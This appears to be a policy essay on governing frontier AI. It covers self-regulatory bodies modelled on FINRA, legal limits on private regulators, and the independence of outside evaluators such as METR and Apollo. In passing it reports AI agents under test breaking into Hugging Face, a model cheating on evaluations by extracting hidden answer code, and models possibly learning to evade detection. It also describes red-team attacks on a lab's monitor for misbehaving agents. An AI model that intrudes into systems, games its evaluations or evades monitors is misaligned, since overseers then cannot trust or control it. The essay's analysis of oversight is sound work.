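The best evidence about supervision comes from FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which both ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The SEC investigated and in August 1996 censured the association for failing to police its dealers, who had too much influence over it. The association agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give outsiders at least half the seats on its boards.

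The association had therefore failed as critics of self-regulation would expect. A public agency with its own investigators was able to force it to change, whereas an authority without a supervisor would have had to reform itself.

Critics say FINRA is still too lenient with large firms. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, who thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. If a firm saves $10 million a year by neglecting compliance and pays one $5 million fine every three years, it nets $25 million in that time.

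FINRA can label high-risk brokerages "restricted". In the first year it restricted none, although SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that advises on securities lawsuits, had found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. This evidence is only suggestive, because SLCG used only public records and some of the worst firms may have avoided the label by cutting staff, which the rule gives each firm one chance to do.

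FINRA's defenders can point to its penalties against well-known members. In June 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine ever, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million in compensation. The fine was about 6% of Robinhood's revenue the previous year. Members' fees also pay for inspections that taxpayers would otherwise have to fund or that nobody would carry out. This doesn't show that FINRA is as strict as a public agency would be, because no public agency alone polices a comparable group of American brokers.

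### From 3,000 firms to five

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whereas an AI body might have five. If those five paid equally, each would supply a fifth of the budget. A small membership also changes how the members treat each other.

If 3,000 brokerages fill ten industry seats, a typical firm has about a 1 in 300 chance of holding one at any time. A governor who votes for a penalty will probably never face a vote by the penalized firm. In an AI standards body with five laboratories, each could have a permanent seat and would judge its rivals' models every few months.

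Suppose laboratory A has doubts about B's new model. Delaying it would bring A $50 million in extra sales, but B could then delay A's next model, which would cost A $200 million. A does better by approving B's model and expecting the same in return. If A has nothing to release for a year, though, it has less to fear from retaliation and may vote for a delay even when B's model is safe. Either way, A's vote is a poor guide to the model's safety. The simplest solution is to let laboratories comment on general rules but keep their representatives out of decisions about particular models.

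Penalties are also harder to use. If FINRA expels one brokerage, its customers can move to thousands of others. Barring one of five frontier laboratories from releasing models would disrupt businesses, and perhaps government agencies, that depend on its products. A laboratory could also threaten to leave a voluntary body, and if one of the largest members left, the body would have trouble presenting its rules as a standard for the whole industry.

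In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier partly addresses his concern, but a start-up that reached the frontier would have to pass tests that its largest competitors had helped to design.

### Rivals who agree to slow down

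Competition law could limit what the laboratories do together. Officials who enforce it doubt AI companies need an exemption for safety work, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety.

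The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies share. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that rivals could usually exchange technical information about cyber threats, and the same reasoning should cover a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards. It does not clearly cover an agreement on when to release models or how fast to develop them, so Hassabis's idea of a coordinated slowdown is among the riskiest parts of his plan for a purely private body to carry out. Courts have given bodies under SEC supervision some protection from antitrust suits, which gives the laboratories another reason to want a public supervisor.

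### What a private regulator may decide

A voluntary standards body raises few constitutional problems because it uses no government power. The problems begin when a law requires companies to get the body's approval before selling a product, as in the second stage of Hassabis's plan.

In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed prices and a public commission decided whether to adopt them. A private body may therefore help regulate its industry if a public agency has real authority over that body. Recent cases about horse racing and FINRA concern how much authority is enough and how early the agency must be able to use it.

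The first disputes over the horseracing authority, whose board has a majority of outsiders, were about its rules. In November 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled against the authority because the FTC could reject its rules for conflicting with the statute but not for being unwise. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the rules itself, and the appeals courts that then considered the rule-making power accepted it.

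The federal appeals courts disagreed about the authority's power to punish. The Sixth Circuit in 2023 and the Eighth Circuit in 2024 upheld its enforcement powers, partly because the FTC could review its penalties. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that this review came too late, after the authority had investigated, charged and punished someone. It said FINRA was different because the SEC can take back FINRA's enforcement powers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuit judgments and told both courts to reconsider. The Court had just upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company estimates how much money is needed and a public agency makes the final decision.

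The case began when FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage that it accused of ignoring an earlier disciplinary order. An expulsion normally takes effect before the SEC reviews it, and Alpine argued that it would be out of business by then. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for review had run out. The ruling was preliminary and covered only one kind of penalty, and the court did not find FINRA as a whole unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

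The cases suggest that a compulsory AI body would need a public agency that could reject or rewrite its test standards on policy grounds and quickly overturn its refusals. A refused model would rarely bankrupt its developer, so, unlike in Alpine's case, the agency might not have to act before the refusal took effect. But if Ball is right about how quickly developers must recover their costs, an appeal that took six months would be of little use.

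These limits mainly protect applicants, since no laboratory will appeal a wrongful approval of its own model. Congress would need to let the agency review approvals on its own initiative, and to require the body to send the agency the test results.

### Rules paid for by someone else

One way to keep industry funding is to stop it from reaching the people who write the standards. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy propose separating three functions: defining what counts as safe, building the testing equipment, and evaluating models. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an existing engineering body such as MLCommons, but could not fund work on the definitions.

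The separation seems affordable. Sixty specialists at $300,000 each would cost $18 million a year. That is nearly twice the budget of the government's testing centre, but small compared with the cost of running large tests on every frontier model, which the laboratories would help cover.

It would not remove the laboratories' influence completely, because whoever pays for the tools affects what anyone can measure. If the specialists require a test of how an AI agent behaves over several weeks, but the shared equipment can run for only a few hours, evaluators cannot use it to carry out the test. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also point out that laboratories currently grant access to each model at their own discretion. An independent evaluator can then test only what a laboratory chooses to show it, even if all the evaluator's money comes from elsewhere.

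### The accounting model

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) objects to putting any federal agency in charge, because *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves its head answerable to the president. Gadinis would prefer an independent board to write standards and outside auditors to check that each laboratory follows them.

His precedent is international accounting. In 1973 the profession set up a committee in London to write accounting standards, and for 25 years it was, in his words, "a club". The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the profession replaced it with a board whose members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions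 now require the board's standards.

This is a promising design for the people who write AI standards, because it covers their jobs and pay as well as the number of board seats. But the club reformed because a public agency could withhold something the club wanted. An AI board would need similar pressure from a government, or from large customers and insurers who refused to deal with laboratories that did not comply.

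The American accounting board has also given way to political pressure, even though no president can fire its members. In 1993 it proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have reduced reported profits. Technology companies were among the strongest opponents. The Senate voted 88 to 9 in 1994 for a resolution against the plan, and the board dropped it that December. It adopted the rule only in 2004, after the Enron accounting scandal. AI companies have at least as much reason to lobby legislators about a standard that could stop a release.

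Another problem arises if the laboratories choose and pay their own auditors. A panel advising California's governor recommended in November that the state consider assigning auditors instead, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

### Public authority over private testers

Other critics want the government to make the final decisions, with private bodies doing at most some of the work. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, takes this position in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that, at a minimum, developers should advise on safety standards but not write them alone, and a government authority should issue the final standards,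 which should be compulsory.

ARI's fuller plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would have a regulator draw on industry practice, government analysis and independent research. The government, like Sunstein's commission, could also act against an imminent threat that the standards did not cover, and a court would promptly review its action.

Under the same plan, standards could never fall below a level already set. That would stop the laboratories from gradually lobbying a rule away. It would also make mistakes permanent, and AI tests go out of date quickly. A regulator that knows it can't relax a rule may hesitate to adopt a strict one. Letting the regulator loosen a standard would be safer, provided it publishes its evidence and the laboratories have no vote.

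Technical standards could also come from a more open private process. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute invited industry, government, academics and civil society to help write a standard for managing frontier AI risks (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Three companies would find it harder to control this process, but a committee that needs broad agreement may be too slow for models that change every few months. A public regulator could use the committee's standards for settled matters, such as how to report an incident, and write the newest safety tests itself.

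A government agency that supervises a standards body also needs its own experts. The SEC could discipline the securities dealers' association in 1996 because SEC staff could examine trading records and recognise what the association had missed. A federal supervisor with few AI specialists could not check an AI standards body's work in this way.

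## Outside evaluators and auditors of AI models

Private organisations already do some of the specialist testing that a supervisor would need. An evaluator tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, while an auditor checks a company's claims or conduct against a standard. The two jobs overlap for AI because there are few agreed standards to audit against.

### How an evaluation comes about

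The developer usually decides whether an outside evaluation happens. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article on AI regulators, the developer picks the evaluator and grants access one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement.

One of the best-known evaluators is METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model whose release the White House had asked to limit. OpenAI answered a questionnaire and gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem.

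In return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had the right to review and approve what METR published. According to METR (2026), both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

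METR published its summary on 26 June, the day OpenAI opened its limited preview. METR did not believe that the model had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded to a worse result.

A less favourable review came too late to affect a release. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. On 8 May, when Opus 4.6 had been on sale for three months, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The criticism did affect the report, which METR expected Anthropic to revise, but not the model.

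An evaluator's bad result does not by itself stop a release. AI companies can limit evaluators' access or skip their evaluations, according to the Associated Press.

### Who pays the evaluator

METR relies mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that it needs a lot of money because it has to compete with AI laboratories for staff.

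METR does accept free use of the companies' models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 of free credits. That is about 0.6% of the $71 million, so METR could probably have paid for the credits itself.

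METR depends on the companies mostly for information and cooperation, and refusing their money does not reduce that need. For example, METR could not have bought the transcripts of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

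Commercial evaluators can have business ties to the firms they assess. In September Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the company they assess. Anthropic pays Faculty directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

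The letter has a point, because a rule that covers only the assessment fee would leave out other income that depends on the laboratory. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million from assessing a laboratory's model, and its parent company earns $50 million a year from selling services built on that laboratory's models. A harsh report would put far more than the $2 million at risk.

### What the developer can keep out of the report

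METR has gradually won more freedom to publish. Early in 2026 it studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. The four companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication to notify them, but none had the right to approve it.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company could redact information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

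A company could also leave the study unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. This could make the industry look safer than it is. If six companies joined such a study and the two with the worst results left, the published findings would describe only the best four, and readers would not know that there had been six. Announcing the participants at the start would let readers see which companies had left.

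OpenAI set the dates that the Hugging Face investigation would cover and the seven questions that the investigators would answer. It could redact any non-public information except the basic scope and terms of the work. It also limited the report to 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They first had two days on site. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total.

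That is short compared with what METR thinks such work requires. A full investigation of the causes could take weeks or months. In an outline summarised by The Decoder, METR asks that investigators be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

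Earlier in the negotiations, as late as 5 October, both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

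By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal access close to that of its own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes this as the top level of a three-level system. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

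| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (top level) | Six researchers with access close to an employee's | Anthropic cannot block a report and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture |
| Middle-level evaluators at Anthropic | More information than at the lowest level | No approval needed |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest level) | Narrow reviews of biological risks | Anthropic must give permission |
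| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR may also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. This helps deter the company from hiding a finding without good reason, because readers would probably hear about it.

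However, Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and build a working relationship. A new evaluator therefore has to earn the freedom to publish from the company it is assessing. If it wants to move up a level, it has a reason to make its first reports agreeable.

Under an unusual restriction in its terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI against reports based on gossip, but a worried employee's warning may be hard to confirm without the company's help.

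Employees may also be afraid to talk. In the autumn OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also said former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties, and an embedded evaluator depends on such conversations.

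Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements and thinks it chose good evaluators, but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo will see what OpenAI selects for each assessment, whereas an employee can look around. Others doubt that the teams are large enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have teams of resident examiners who rotate.

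Small teams can still find problems. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March, with one person from METR, also found some. These results show that inside access is useful, but we don't know how much such small teams missed.

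### The auditor in the White House accord

The White House accord calls for each signatory to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by CNBC. The company chooses its partner, and because that partner can be an evaluator, a test of one model might satisfy this term as well as an audit of the whole company would.

OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible. Anthropic could probably make the same claim about METR or Faculty. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would check whether companies kept their commitments. The accord therefore adds an end-of-year deadline to what the two companies had already promised, and may matter more for the signatories that had promised nothing.

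Under the accord, companies choose their own auditors. A panel advised California's governor to consider assigning auditors instead.

### Thirty days with an evaluator the laboratory hires

A laboratory plans to release a model in 30 days. It claims that the model's safeguards fail against no more than 2% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, but the true figure is 10%.

1. **Day 30.** The laboratory hires an evaluator it has used before, for $1 million. Both expect three more contracts over the next year. The contract covers cyberattacks only and lets the laboratory approve the report.
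2. **Day 28.** The evaluator already knows the laboratory's systems, so it starts testing after two days.
3. **Day 10.** It reports that 10 of 100 attempts succeeded. The laboratory objects that only two of the ten produced a complete, working attack, and asks the evaluator to count only those.
4. **Day 5.** The evaluator accepts the new definition. The laboratory removes the description of the other eight as confidential.
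5. **Day 0.** The laboratory releases the model, along with a report of a 2% failure rate.

The laboratory chose its definition after seeing the results. That definition might still be the better one, and nobody has taken a bribe or invented a result. An evaluator that insisted on 10% would risk losing $3 million of future work, and the laboratory could release the model anyway.

A non-profit that takes no fee would not lose the $3 million. But if it had signed terms like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, the laboratory could still have blocked the 10% figure and invited a different evaluator next time.

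### The same 30 days with an assigned evaluator

In the second version, a public office runs the system. It has already published its definition of a failed safeguard and a limit of 5%. The laboratories pay into a common pool each year, whatever the results.

1. **Day 30.** The office draws an evaluator at random from a list of qualified organisations with no other business with the laboratory. The pool pays it a fixed $1 million.
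2. **Day 20.** After ten days spent learning the laboratory's systems, the evaluator starts testing.
3. **Day 12.** It sends its results to the office and the laboratory at the same time.
4. **Days 12 to 5.** A second evaluator, whose identity the first does not know, repeats the 100 attempts on the same version of the model.
5. **Days 5 to 0.** The laboratory proposes redactions, and the office decides on them and publishes the report.

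An honest first evaluator reports about 10%, which is over the limit. If the law lets the office block a release, the laboratory has to improve its safeguards before it can release the model. Otherwise, the public at least learns the result before the model goes on sale.

The second evaluator's job is to catch a dishonest report. Suppose the first evaluator reports a 2% failure rate when the true rate is 10%. Chance affects any sample, so the office needs a rule for when to investigate. If it investigates whenever the second evaluator finds six or more failures in 100 attempts, it will catch the false report about 94% of the time. If the true rate is 2%, it will wrongly investigate an honest report less than 2% of the time.

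A smaller sample works much less well. With 20 attempts, if the office investigated after two or more failures, it would catch only 61% of such false reports and would wrongly suspect 6% of honest ones. Software can repeat most attempts of this kind automatically, which is easier than sending an engineer back to test a factory chimney again.

This design copies the one that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful, but an AI version would face several problems that Gujarat's did not.

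### Too few evaluators to draw from

Gujarat's experiment used dozens of audit firms, but the list for frontier AI would be short. If it had eight names, three might do other business with the laboratory being audited and three might be working inside its rivals. The random draw would then be between the remaining two, and the laboratory could build relationships with both.

METR already has agreements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. One measure under discussion in the negotiations Reuters described would stop an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks to a competitor, but it would also further shrink the list of available evaluators and make it harder to compare laboratories.

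Random assignment also leaves less time for testing. In the example, the assigned evaluator had eight days for testing, compared with 18 for the hired one, because it had to learn unfamiliar systems and leave a week for the second evaluator. With the longer assignments that Duflo and colleagues suggest, it would have to learn the systems only once.

### Spreading secrets

An evaluator may hold unreleased models, methods for defeating their safeguards and details of their training. Every additional organisation with this material gives attackers another target. If each evaluator has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak rises from 2% with one evaluator to about 15% with eight (1 − 0.98⁸).

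In March 2026, attackers stole a digital key that METR used to run public models, and they later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive (METR, 2026). It sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive from most of its own staff (METR, 2026). A new and smaller evaluator might not be able to do the same.

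The evaluators could instead work entirely on the laboratory's premises and computers, but then the laboratory could learn the secret tests. The risk would be greater if its employees observed embedded teams at work, which Reuters reports is one proposal. A secure site run by the public office would avoid this, if the laboratories were willing to put their models there and the government could pay for the computing.

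### People with the same training

A second evaluator is most useful when it notices what the first one missed. Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of overlooking a danger. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it 9% of the time. If they learned the same methods, and the second has an 80% chance of overlooking the danger when the first does, both will overlook it 24% of the time.

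Shared methods are likely because evaluators hire from the same small group of people as the laboratories. Barnes says that METR's staff need to keep up with the newest safety research and might otherwise work at a frontier developer. Many could presumably get a job at one later. If evaluators favour possible employers as the patent examiners did, choosing an evaluator at random would not help, because every laboratory is a possible employer.

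The office could reduce the problem by choosing second evaluators from other fields, such as experts in computer security or biology who don't want to work in AI. They might repeat a scripted test well but struggle to judge an unfamiliar argument about how a model was trained.

### Honest evaluators who disagree

A backcheck works only if two honest people would get similar results. AI evaluation is far from meeting that standard, as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

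METR estimated about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it excluded those attempts. It did not consider any of these figures robust. Two honest evaluators with the same data could therefore reach figures that differ by a factor of more than 20, and an office that looked only at the gap might accuse one of them of fraud.

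Publishing the scoring rule in advance would solve this problem, but tests also go out of date. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that models soon reach the top scores on a benchmark, that results often come without any statement of uncertainty, and that a certificate issued on one date is weak evidence about a system that keeps changing. If an office fixed its rules for two years, its results would be consistent, but its tests would no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

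Some questions may take more than 30 days to answer under either design. METR warned that future models that seem better behaved may only have learned to avoid detection. It considers this impossible to check in a traditional evaluation before release, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI are an attempt at that kind of work. The office could still assign a team to such an assessment and pay it from the pool, but a second team could not repeat the work in a week. The second team could read the first team's evidence and publish its disagreements, but the laboratory would have to let two sets of outsiders see its most closely guarded records.
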